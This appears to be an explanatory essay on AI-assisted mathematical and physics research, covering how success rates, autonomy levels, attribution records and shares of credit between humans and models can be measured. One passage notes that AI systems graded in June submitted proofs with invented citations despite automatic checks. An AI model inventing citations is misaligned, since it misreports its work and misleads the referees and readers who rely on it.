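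Accounts of such projects can't show how often the projects succeed. Suppose 100 physicists try something similar, five succeed and only those five write about it. Readers will see only successes, even though 95% of the attempts failed. Schwartz now has four or five projects running at once and says that most of his attempts at ambitious problems fail. Calculating a success rate would require counting those failures, but he describes only the success in detail.

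The cases also lack a fair comparison. The models' failure on a single prompt is a weak test of AI alone, since a harness with the same budget as the supervised project might have done better. There was no human-alone arm. Schwartz is also an expert who has worked with machine learning for over a decade, and a typical physicist might have taken longer or accepted the wrong formula.

*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news summary, counts six published papers that used Aletheia. Aletheia did essentially all the work in two, people did most of it in two, and both contributed significantly in the other two. DeepMind labels such papers by how autonomous the AI was. The six papers show that all three arrangements can lead to a paper, but not which works best, because the mathematicians didn't assign problems to the arrangements at random.

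A researcher can make a single case more informative by announcing the problem, the rules and a deadline beforehand, then publishing the result whether or not the attempt succeeds. A department could do this for a year's projects and calculate a success rate.

### What the autumn 2026 proofs left for people to do

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. At least three were important enough for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

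Tao's trade-off no longer holds in its early form, since AI can now do nearly all the work on some very hard problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so the extent of human guidance on the others is uncertain. But with 4,000 problems, people can't have spent anywhere near as long guiding each one as the two weeks Schwartz spent on his. OpenAI also reported how many problems the model attempted, which partly answers Tao's complaint about unreported failures. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

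Mathematicians did much of their work before the model started and after it finished. One task was to check the results. About 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, and nobody had done this for the release by October 10. This check is needed because a correct proof can answer the wrong question, as happened with the 50 trivial answers to Erdős problems.

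The other 58%, about 216 results, needed ordinary refereeing. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. In June, 30 First Proof referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, about one and a half referee-days per solution. At that rate, 216 results would take more than 300 days of expert work, and longer if the proofs were longer. AI can do part of this checking, but the systems graded in June also had automatic checks and still submitted proofs with invented citations.

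People also did part of the explaining. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an earlier example, covers the first Erdős problem that AI is known to have solved by itself without an existing solution in the literature. The proof was in Lean and hard to read, so a person wrote a readable version with ChatGPT, which supplied much of the wording. The person checked everything by hand.

Specialists could also see connections that the solutions might not make clear. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the October release. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in solutions to two very different problems. His observation is a good starting point for studying why those proofs work and where else the technique might apply. It also shows that an autonomous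 proof can depend on methods that people developed.

Most of the questions also came from mathematicians, who had posed them over many decades. AI had begun to help choose which problems mattered. Leech and colleagues note that the solved problems include 90 from an AI-compiled ranking of the 500 most important open problems. But ranking known problems is easier than thinking of a new one worth years of work. Schwartz wrote in early 2026 that models could not tell which problems were interesting, and called the missing ability "taste".

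No First Proof batch tests how well AI finds good conjectures and definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving theorems, but in June they had no concrete proposal for measuring it. It would also be hard to test how well a mathematician and a model choose problems together, because it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

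## Recording who did what

*Attribution* is an account of which party supplied which part of a joint result. A joint score doesn't provide this account. If a physicist and a model together solve 65 problems out of 100, they score 65 whether the physicist had most of the ideas or only passed on the questions. Without clear transcripts, nobody can tell how much OpenAI's staff contributed to its First Proof solutions.

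### What has to be saved

A finished paper doesn't show who did what. The physicist's formula looks the same in print whether the physicist caught the missing factor of two, the model caught it, or the model found it while answering a question from the physicist.

A paper's style is no better as evidence, because whoever wrote the sentences may not have had the ideas. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* describes a project in which the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo took the overall strategy for a proof from DeepMind's agent Aletheia but wrote the paper themselves. In places, they kept only Aletheia's statements and found their own proofs. The reverse also happens. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that an AI system can write most of a text while carrying out a plan that a person had already formed.

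To tell such cases apart, somebody has to save the prompts, including any notes or files the model could read, and the model's unedited replies. Dated edits show whether the physicist corrected the formula before or after the model mentioned the problem. A log of checks shows who confirmed each step and which steps nobody confirmed. Failed attempts matter too, though people are most likely to throw them away. A failed attempt may contain the idea that later worked, and picking the one good answer out of ten is itself a contribution.

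Aletheia solved four Erdős problems that turned out to have solutions in the literature already. DeepMind's team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it hadn't taken the answers directly from those papers, because the answers alone would not have shown whether it had.

A complete record can be too long to read. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, suggest that publications may need two layers: a machine-readable record complete enough for others to reproduce the work, and an explanation for people. They expect it to be difficult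 to keep the two consistent.

### DeepMind's levels and interaction cards

An *autonomy level* is a label for how much of a result the AI produced without human intellectual input. DeepMind modelled its levels on those for self-driving cars. At level H, people produced the core mathematics, and AI at most helped with tasks such as literature searches and routine proofs. At level C, people and AI both made essential contributions. At level A, AI produced all of the core mathematics.

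A number from 0 to 4 then gives the significance of the result. Level 0 is about as novel as a student exercise, level 1 is new but too minor for a research paper, and level 2 is publishable. Level 3 is a major advance that one of the top five mathematics journals would publish, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This number matters because a solved open problem isn't necessarily a hard one, as Tao warned about the Erdős problems.

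DeepMind rated three of Aletheia's Erdős solutions A0 and one A1. It gave every paper it classified a significance level of 2. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably be level 4, but whether it is C4 or A4 depends on what Alpöge contributed before Claude got further on the proof.

Some of the boundaries are debatable. DeepMind uses level H when a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI contributes no mathematics, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. Level H covers everything from a literature search to a decisive inspiration. The Erdős solutions are at level A, although mathematicians had to pick them out from many wrong answers. That sorting added little mathematics, but a reader might wrongly assume that a level A system can be left to work alone.

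DeepMind supplements the labels with human-AI interaction cards, which summarise the main steps of a project. The card for Lee and Seo's paper concerns independent sets, which are groups of points in a network with no two directly connected. Physicists use them to model gas molecules that repel each other. In slightly simplified form, the card reads:

| Step | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Posed an inequality about independent sets |
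| 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Proved it correctly |
| 3 | Human | Posed a harder version (in the physical model, with two kinds of molecule) |
| 4 | Aletheia | Outlined a proof, with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas |
| 5 | Human | Worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs |

The paper is at level C, and the card shows that the AI planned the proof and the mathematicians filled in the details, the reverse of what people often imagine.

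The card leaves out failed attempts. DeepMind mentions in a footnote elsewhere in the paper that Lee and Seo also gave the harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Someone reading only the card might think a good plan was easier to get than it was. The card also credits the first proof to Gemini 3 Deep Think, while the paper's main text credits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This may be just a slip, but it shows why readers need the original files as well as a summary. DeepMind links each card to the prompts and outputs, and suggests that for level C and A papers, researchers should publish at least those that contain the AI's essential insights.

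### Five scales in place of one label

Tian and Narayanan divide the research process into stages and rate each stage separately. They developed the scheme for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, but most of it would work for any mathematical subject. It has two scales for checking because a proof may depend on both reasoning and computation:

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
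|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation (F) | A human supplied a specific problem | AI reformulated it in a way that changed the research direction | AI found the question, given only a broad field, and explained why it mattered | – |
| Solution (S) | Direct prompting, with at most brief follow-ups | Sustained exchange between human and AI | Automated loop using programs, evaluators or several agents | – |
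| Analytical checking (A) | Nobody has checked all of the essential reasoning | The authors or their collaborators checked it | An independent expert checked it | A proof assistant such as Lean checked it |
| Numerical certificates (N) | The proof doesn't depend on computation | Ordinary evidence, such as simulations | Rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic | Somebody reproduced the certificate independently or verified it formally |
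| Exposition (T) | AI wrote it under human direction | The authors revised an AI draft | Humans wrote or substantially reorganised it | – |

The letter A here stands for analytical checking and has nothing to do with DeepMind's level A.

One of their cases is a project by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on the binary deletion channel, which loses some of the bits sent through it without marking where they were. The channel's capacity is the highest rate at which anyone can send information through it reliably. Papailiopoulos published bounds that determine the capacity to within one hundredth of a bit. Tian and Narayanan classify the work like this:

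| Level | Reason |
|---|---|
| F-0 | Papailiopoulos posed the question |
| S-2 | Agents built on several models developed arguments, ran numerical checks and reviewed each other's proofs |
| A-0* | Papailiopoulos said publicly that he did not fully understand the proof |
| N-2 | The published code checks the numerical parts with exact or interval arithmetic |
| T-0 | Agents drafted and revised the manuscript under his direction |

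The asterisk means that Tian and Narayanan inferred the level instead of finding it in the paper's disclosure.

AI systems produced one of the recent proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single bit computed from a string can reveal about a noisy copy of that string. The proof's authors gave high-level direction and feedback. This project and the deletion-channel proof would probably get the same letter on DeepMind's scale. But the Courtade–Kumar proof is at A-3, because Lean has checked it, whereas the deletion-channel proof is at A-0*. A reader who saw only the autonomy level would not know that the Courtade–Kumar proof was ready to build on while the deletion-channel proof was provisional.

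Even the words "computer-checked" could mislead that reader. A proof like Papailiopoulos's has two links:

theorem → finite list of numerical claims → verified numerical claims

The N-2 certificate covers only the second arrow. The first arrow is the argument that the theorem follows if all the numerical claims are true, and nobody is known to have checked that argument completely. Tian and Narayanan hold that a result is only as secure as its weakest essential link.

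The scheme depends on what authors disclose. Tian and Narayanan list 24 results, and they could not assign a solution level to 11 because the authors had said too little about how they used the AI. They could not assign a level for analytical checking to nine, where the authors had often accepted responsibility for the paper without stating that they had checked the whole proof.

All 24 results are at F-0, which suggests that people still choose most of the questions. But the cases are illustrative rather than representative, and Tian and Narayanan suspect that some authors might not admit that AI found the question.

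The levels describe how people and AI worked together, but not how much credit each deserves. Tian and Narayanan advise authors to describe separate components, such as a lemma or a construction, when they can. A two-line lemma from an AI may deserve a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. If the authors later check the lemma, the rating for checking improves, but the lemma still came from the AI.

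### Tracing decisions through a conversation

The smallest contributions are single decisions made during the work. Ye argues that AI can shape these decisions without people noticing, and cites *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026), which describes CoTrace, a system built to find them in transcripts.

CoTrace first identifies what the person and the model are trying to produce. It then breaks this into requirements small enough to check individually, and finds the turns in which the person or the model created, revised or deleted each one. Finally, a language model judges which earlier actions influenced each requirement. For example, a physicist and a model analyzing data might require that measurements below a certain field strength be excluded. If the model proposed the exclusion, it contributed directly. If the physicist proposed it after seeing an odd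 point in the model's plot, the physicist created the requirement and the model influenced it indirectly.

For each party, CoTrace adds up these influences:

contribution of a party to a requirement = Σ (influence of each of that party's actions on the requirement)

It does this separately for shaping the goal and for carrying out the work.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 96% to 99% of the carrying out but only 11% to 26% of the shaping. Its share of the shaping was larger for smaller decisions. It rarely set the overall goal but created 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. The requirements it added were often technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness. In research, such details can change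 a result, as Schwartz found when Claude left a source of uncertainty out of a plot.

Kim and colleagues then showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning sessions with an AI. Nine said it made them aware of something they had missed. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants lowered their rating of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

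Their ratings of the AI's role in shaping the goal changed less consistently. The typical change was large, at 1.6 points, but some people raised their rating and others lowered it, so the average fell by only 0.4. People therefore misjudged the AI's influence, but these ratings don't show that they generally underestimated it. The evidence that they overlooked small decisions comes mainly from the conversation logs and what participants said. Kim and colleagues also warn that people may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen.

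CoTrace may miss decisions that an AI makes without announcing them. In a separate set of conversations, autonomous agents created only 5% of the requirements in academic writing and 6% in data analysis, far less than the chatbots did. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. The agents may instead have made decisions while using their tools without stating them. In simulations, an agent's share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9% when it had to send a message before using a tool. Some of that increase could have come from agents reporting more of their decisions rather than making more. For research agents, a transcript should therefore include the code and tool calls as well as the chat.

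The result also depends on how the person asks. When a simulated user gave only vague directions, the AI's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. The same model can mostly follow instructions with one physicist and do most of the planning with another, so attribution from one session shouldn't be treated as a general description of the model.

Finally, people who agree about what happened can still interpret it differently. Two graduate students used CoTrace to review how students had used AI in an assignment. They identified similar patterns, but one gave a student 0 and the other kept that student's original mark of 100.

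### Records that depend on self-reports

Most published accounts of AI's role come from the people who did the work. Akiyama (2026) gives a fairly detailed one in *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*. Akiyama, who chose the problem and gave the instructions, names the models behind the initial research, the first Lean proof and its later simplification, but calls these "workflow-level attributions", not a verified record of which model produced each lemma. Lean can confirm that the theorem is true, but it can't check whether this history is accurate.

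The byline may show even less about who did what. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the author of the Navier–Stokes paper, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together.

Self-reports can overstate or understate the AI's role. DeepMind warns that mathematicians have an incentive to exaggerate it because doing so brings them publicity. Ye describes the opposite incentive among journalists in Chinese newsrooms, who often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. A scientist applying for a job might have the same worry. Asking authors to write longer statements won't remove either incentive.

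A joint evaluation can avoid part of this problem because the evaluator supplies the system and can save every prompt, reply and file automatically. The record will still miss an idea the physicist had while walking home, or a question typed into another chatbot on a phone. Ye also warns that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance. If people expect the logs to count against them, they may do more of their work elsewhere, making the record less complete. A sensible precaution is to agree before the test who may read the logs and what they may use them for.

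Even a perfect record of a long exchange may not show clearly who contributed what. A physicist might suggest a method, the model might find a flaw, and the physicist's attempt to fix it might prompt the model to try something else. Tian and Narayanan accept that such contributions can be too intertwined to separate, and recommend describing the collaboration as a whole while identifying any decisive steps that can be distinguished. A short card can make a project look more orderly than it was. DeepMind's card for another paper has just five steps, although DeepMind says elsewhere that the interaction was too messy to replicate exactly.

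Ye mainly objects that a record of where a judgement came from can't show whether anyone takes responsibility for it. A peer reviewer might adopt an AI's objection after checking it carefully, or submit the same objection without being able to explain it. Ye proposes identifying the decisions that somebody must be able to explain, defend when challenged and correct if wrong. In the physicist's project, these might include the choice of approximation and the decision that the formula was ready to publish. This requires much less paperwork than tracing every requirement, and it would have revealed the main weakness of the deletion-channel proof, which is that its author could not fully explain it.

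### Earlier work that the model absorbed

Crediting only the physicist and the model leaves out everyone whose work the model learned from. This can matter even when a proof is correct, as with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reports that the committee at first refused to release the 1,147 pages before checking them, although mathematicians had called for them to be published.

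*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues dated November 25, 2026, reported two shortcomings in OpenAI's work. First, the formal theorem OpenAI offered was initially a bit too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Second, the earlier work on which the construction rests was "not properly credited".

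Lean couldn't have detected either fault, because it can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem or who first had an idea. Douglas and colleagues were still checking the formal statement against the intended problem in early November. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* explains that its papers have only human authors partly because someone has to answer for the fairness of the citations as well as the correctness of the mathematics.

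The dispute about releasing the material was also partly about credit. Douglas and colleagues argued that a short, fixed delay would let reviewers publish a proof with an account of its problems. But until the release, outsiders could not check whether the proof had used their work. The committee accepted that a group like theirs shouldn't set such a policy for itself. It released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, and promised to keep checking how fairly the proofs credit earlier work.

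Tian and Narayanan's scheme would not have recorded the missing credit. They leave out the origins of earlier ideas because scholars faced that problem long before AI, but AI makes it harder. A mathematician can usually say which papers they read, while a model may reproduce something from its training data with no record of its source. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* calls this "subconscious plagiarism" and acknowledges that searching Aletheia's logs could not rule it out.

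The experts could compare the Yang–Mills proof with published work, but unpublished work is much harder to trace. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent about a year on related problems with Alpöge, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster later asked OpenAI whether its model had been able to use the drafts. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer him about training. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether the model learned from the drafts, and he accuses nobody. OpenAI denies that its researchers and agents had early access to the work.

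*Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026) raises the same concern. The conjecture relates the mass of a spacetime to the area of its black holes. An OpenAI paper on the conjecture appeared the week before the mathematicians posted their own, and it began with equations they recognised as modified versions of theirs. They had circulated notes privately but say they can't know whether the notes influenced OpenAI's results. The similarity could be a coincidence, since two groups working on the same problem may well arrive at similar equations.

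Even all 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run could not settle such a question, because they record only what the agents did during those 88 hours, not what the model had learned before. A developer could let an independent auditor search the training data for the disputed drafts. A match would show the model had been exposed to them, but not that it had used them. Finding no match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because information can also spread in other ways. OpenAI says it started work on the problem after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and just knowing that a problem is solvable can help.

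Evaluators can prevent much of this uncertainty in a planned test. They can choose a model whose training ended before anyone wrote down a solution, and ask anyone who knows it to keep it out of all AI tools until the test is over.

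## Turning contributions into shares of credit

Even a complete record of a project doesn't settle how to divide the credit. People often want a percentage, but "the AI did 80%" could mean that the AI did 80% of the work, that 80% of the result depended on it, or that it bears 80% of the responsibility.

Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) proved theorems in algebra with Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates and ranks ideas. In *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*, they declined to treat an estimated share such as "approximately 80%" as a measurement and published a table of ideas instead. The table lists 16 parts of the paper. The AI contributed to 15 and the humans to all 16, so counting rows could give the AI 94% of the credit or the humans 100%. The descriptions in the table are more useful. For example, the AI derived the main formula for finite groups, while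 the humans supplied or substantially repaired the arguments about large numbers.

The amount of work is the easiest of the three to measure, but different measures disagree. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimated what fraction of the steps in a task people saved by using AI. If a task takes n steps with AI and would have taken m without it, the score is:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

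In one study, 40 freelance developers had either one hour or four hours to build a web application. The score averaged 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group. A measure based on how much AI-written code people kept gave only 0.15 and 0.05 for the same sessions. Neither measure shows whether the developers could have built the application without AI.

### The Shapley value for a human and an AI

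Game theorists often use the *Shapley value*, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in the early 1950s, to divide credit for a result according to how much it depended on each party. The calculation adds the parties one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the score.

In the running example, the physicists score 0.30 alone, the model scores 0.50 alone and the pair scores 0.65. If the physicist arrives first, the physicist gets 0.30 and the model adds 0.35. If the model arrives first, it gets 0.50 and the physicist adds 0.15. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

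Human's share = ½ × [f(0, L) + f(K, L) − f(K, 0)] = ½ × (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.225

AI's share = ½ × [f(K, 0) + f(K, L) − f(0, L)] = ½ × (0.50 + 0.35) = 0.425

The shares add up to the pair's score of 0.65, of which the human gets 35% and the AI 65%.

The Shapley value is the only method of dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. A party that never changes the score gets nothing. Parties that always make the same difference to the score get the same share. If an evaluator adds two sets of scores together, each party's share of the combined scores is the sum of its shares from the two sets.

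If the pair scores only 0.45, the human's share is ½ × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125 and the AI's is ½ × (0.50 + 0.15) = 0.325. The human gets 28% of the credit, even though the model alone would have solved five more problems in 100 than the pair did. This happens because the average includes the order in which the physicist comes first, when there is no AI score to lower. A positive share therefore doesn't show that the human improved on the AI.

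An evaluator could instead credit each party only with what it adds to the other:

| | Pair scores 0.65 | Pair scores 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Human's Shapley share | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| AI's Shapley share | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| What the human adds to the AI | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| What the AI adds to the human | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The AI's contribution is the uplift, and the human's is the synergy because the AI is the stronger party here. These figures show that the human lowered the score in the second case, but they don't divide the pair's score into shares because they don't add up to it. Their sum is 0.50 when the pair scores 0.65, and 0.10 when it scores 0.45.

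The two methods can also rank the same contributors differently. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compared programs on 9,720 versions of an optimisation puzzle. The program with the lowest solo performance and the lowest Shapley value added the most to the combination of all the others. A scientist who solves few problems alone, but solves the ones models can't, could get a similarly low Shapley share. What the scientist adds to the rest of the team is the more useful measure for deciding whether to keep them on it.

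With only two parties, the Shapley value has another weakness. Each party gets its solo score plus half the difference between the pair's score and the sum of the solo scores. The gap between the shares therefore always equals the gap between the solo scores, which is 0.20 in both cases above. Like the joint score, the shares don't depend on whether the physicist supplied most of the ideas or only passed on the questions.

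### Why one discovery is not enough

The calculation needs scores for the human alone and the AI alone, on enough tasks to average out luck, and a single discovery provides neither score. Usually nobody knows whether each party would have made the discovery alone. Even if somebody knew, the formula could give only three results. If just one party would have succeeded alone, that party gets all the credit. If both would have, or neither would, each gets half.

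Matthew Schwartz's particle physics paper shows how poorly the formula's shares might reflect who did the work. Schwartz was confident of being able to do the calculation alone, and the models failed when asked to write the whole paper from a single prompt. If Schwartz alone is therefore scored as a success and the models alone as a failure, Schwartz gets 100% of the credit, although Claude did most of the calculating and drafting. The formula counts only whether the paper gets finished and ignores the months that Schwartz thinks Claude saved. Scoring speed instead would make the shares depend on Schwartz's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

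An evaluator could rerun the AI alone on the same problem if the developer still offers the same model. But the physicist now knows the answer, so they can't attempt the problem from scratch, and a different physicist might have different skills.

Adding more parties makes the calculation harder. A Shapley calculation needs scores for seven combinations with three parties and 31 with five. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) distinguishes among the people who choose the problems and run the model, the company that trained it, and the people who digest and explain the solutions, but leaves open how they should divide the credit. If the final result requires all three parties, every smaller combination scores zero and each party gets a third of the credit, regardless of how long its work took.

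Shares also change when better systems appear. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Shapley values to measure how much each program contributed to progress in solving logic problems. It warns that comparing programs from different years is often unfair, because later ones are often improved versions of earlier ones. If a new model scored 0.60 alone and the pair still scored 0.65, the physicist's share would fall from 0.225 to 0.175, even if the physicist worked as before.

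### Replaying a transcript without one contribution

For a single project, an evaluator could remove one contribution from the transcript and see how the work changes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with AI agents that search for information. It deletes one of the ten documents an agent saw at some step, keeps everything before that step the same, and lets the agent continue. The change in what the agent does next shows how much the document mattered.

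A single replay can mislead if the model's answers vary from run to run, or if the model comes up with the deleted idea again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) addressed both problems in studying which sentences matter in a model's reasoning. It generated 100 continuations from each point, considered those in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original, and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. If joint work is similar, the number of steps each party wrote is a poor guide to how much that party mattered.

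Editing the transcript might also change the result even when no ideas are removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested for this by rewording some passages while keeping their ideas. The later idea that these passages seemed to support appeared in 95.8% of unedited replays, 96.0% of replays with reworded passages and 2.1% of replays with the supporting ideas removed. Removing the ideas clearly mattered more than changing the words. But the same model did the replays, the editing and the judging, so its tendencies may have affected all three.

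These studies replayed only models. Suppose the physicist warned the model that a formula breaks down near zero field. An evaluator can delete the warning and run the model 100 times from that point. If the model finds the problem by itself in 40 runs, the warning mattered less than it seemed to. But the physicist's next message may refer to the warning and have to be changed too. Nobody knows what the physicist would have typed instead, or whether they would have raised the problem an hour later.

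Padmakumar and colleagues simulate the steps an average user would have taken without AI. People rated more than 85% of a sample of these steps as at least moderately plausible. But the actual user might have worked differently, and the method assumes that they would have pursued the same intermediate goals. This assumption is reasonable for a routine web application but much less so for original research, where the project could have gone in another direction without a particular idea.

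Replays also don't produce shares that add up. If the physicist and the model both caught the missing factor of two, deleting either correction alone changes nothing, so neither gets credit. If the result needed both the physicist's approximation and the model's integral, deleting either one ruins it, so each seems to deserve all the credit.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier method that solves half of this problem:

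responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the party's action. If both parties caught the missing factor, removing one correction makes the outcome depend on the other, so N is 1 and each party gets ½. If both contributions were necessary, N is 0 and each party gets 1, which adds up to 2, so these numbers can't serve as shares.

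### Credit and the routes not taken

A replay estimates what would have happened without one contribution. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider whether credit should also depend on other ways of reaching the same result. They prove that some common ideas of fairness conflict with giving people an incentive to do the most valuable work.

In their model, a creator chooses among several routes to a result, such as different proofs of one theorem. Some routes may be more valuable to everyone else, for example because one proof is clearer. A rule then divides the value of the chosen route among the contributors. If the rule always gives out exactly that value and never gives extra credit for overlapping contributions, the shares can't depend on the routes not taken. If the rule also gives nothing to people who contribute to none of the routes, the creator sometimes gets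 the most credit by choosing the worst route.

For example, suppose a mathematician can publish either a clear proof worth 1 that rests entirely on someone else's work, or an obscure proof worth 0.01 that is entirely their own. The Shapley value gives the mathematician nothing for the clear proof and 0.01 for the obscure one. A mathematician who cares only about credit will publish the obscure proof, and the community loses 99% of the possible value. The loss approaches 100% as the value of the obscure proof approaches zero. The same incentive would exist if the clear proof came from a model.

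Dropping the condition about overlapping contributions removes the conflict. One rule that satisfies the remaining conditions divides the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed on any route. The mathematician gets half of 1 for the clear proof or half of 0.01 for the obscure one, and so has reason to publish the clear one. But a person whose work nobody used gets as much credit as the person who made the proof possible. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this loosely to citations and acknowledgements, which recognise relevant work without giving it a numerical weight.

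The theorem shows what credit rules can achieve. It doesn't describe how researchers behave, because mathematicians also care about clarity and their colleagues' opinions. The model assumes that adding a party never lowers the value, which excludes the case where the pair scores 0.45.

Subtracting an AI's share from its user's credit could also give users more reason to hide AI help. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which describes AI-guided proofs, warns that this may affect early-career researchers in particular.

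### Whether a percentage means anything

Tian and Narayanan consider a percentage split of credit extremely difficult to calculate and unnecessary. They argue that it has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures. The split may look quite different depending on whether it is based on hours, words, steps in the proof, or the originality or importance of each contribution. Contributions also depend on each other. A researcher may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma, which the researcher then uses to finish the proof.

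In 1974, the biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument about genes and environment by comparing two ways to build a wall (*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men both lay bricks, anyone can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. A physicist and a model that each check half of a list of unrelated integrals are like the first pair, but if the physicist chooses the approximation that makes the integrals possible, they are more like the second.

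The best reply is that an average over many tasks can be meaningful even if a share of credit for one theorem isn't. In the running example, the score defines what the percentage measures, and the solo arms measure what each party can do alone. The human's share of 0.225 is then a definite quantity that another evaluator could try to reproduce.

Lewontin's article also shows the limits of this reply, because such averages depend on the population they come from. Suppose the 100 physics problems consist of 50 routine ones and 50 hard ones:

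| Problems | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Human's share | AI's share | Human's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 63% |
| All 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.225 | 0.425 | 35% |

With 20 routine problems and 80 hard ones, the human's share would rise from 35% to 48%, even though nobody worked differently. An evaluator can reasonably report that physicists received 35% of the credit on a particular test with a particular model, but it doesn't follow that a physicist deserves 35% of the credit for any one solution, or for a discovery outside the test.

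### Responsibility does not follow from contribution

A physicist with a 35% share of the credit bears more than 35% of the responsibility if the published formula is wrong. Douer and Meyer distinguish *causal responsibility*, a person's actual effect on the outcome, from *role responsibility*, the duties that come with the person's position. They applied their model to automated weapons and found that a human's causal responsibility is often low, even when they perform major functions. The human may still be fully responsible in law.

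Publishing a paper creates a similar duty. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference of mathematicians and other scholars, states that responsibility for correctness and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". A mathematician who wrote one prompt and published the resulting proof would be responsible for the whole proof.

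Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people earn credit through effort, talent or sacrifice, but can deserve blame just for being careless. By this argument, a physicist who only glances at a model's formula before publishing it deserves little credit if the formula is right, but may deserve full blame if it is wrong.

Earp and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, found that the public judges in much the same way. In their experiment, 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. They rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a 100-point scale. When the post was helpful, Robin received 12 to 25 fewer points of credit for using a standard chatbot than for writing it without AI. When the post was harmful, using the chatbot didn't significantly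 reduce the blame, and in the UK it added 11 points. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore, so these results come from the other three countries.

In the UK and the US, Robin recovered most of the lost credit by using a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, so people there seem to consider past effort as well as the work done on the day. Chinese participants gave Robin only about 5 points more for using this model than the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. These effects may differ in size for research papers, which are very different from blog posts.

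Holding people responsible for something they couldn't control can be unfair. Douer and Meyer warn that organisations sometimes keep a human in an automated system, and that person takes the blame when it fails. Scientists usually have more control than an operator with seconds to react, because they can delay publication or state which steps nobody has checked. That makes it reasonable to hold them fully responsible for what they publish, however little of it they produced. It also means their institutions should give them enough time to check the work.
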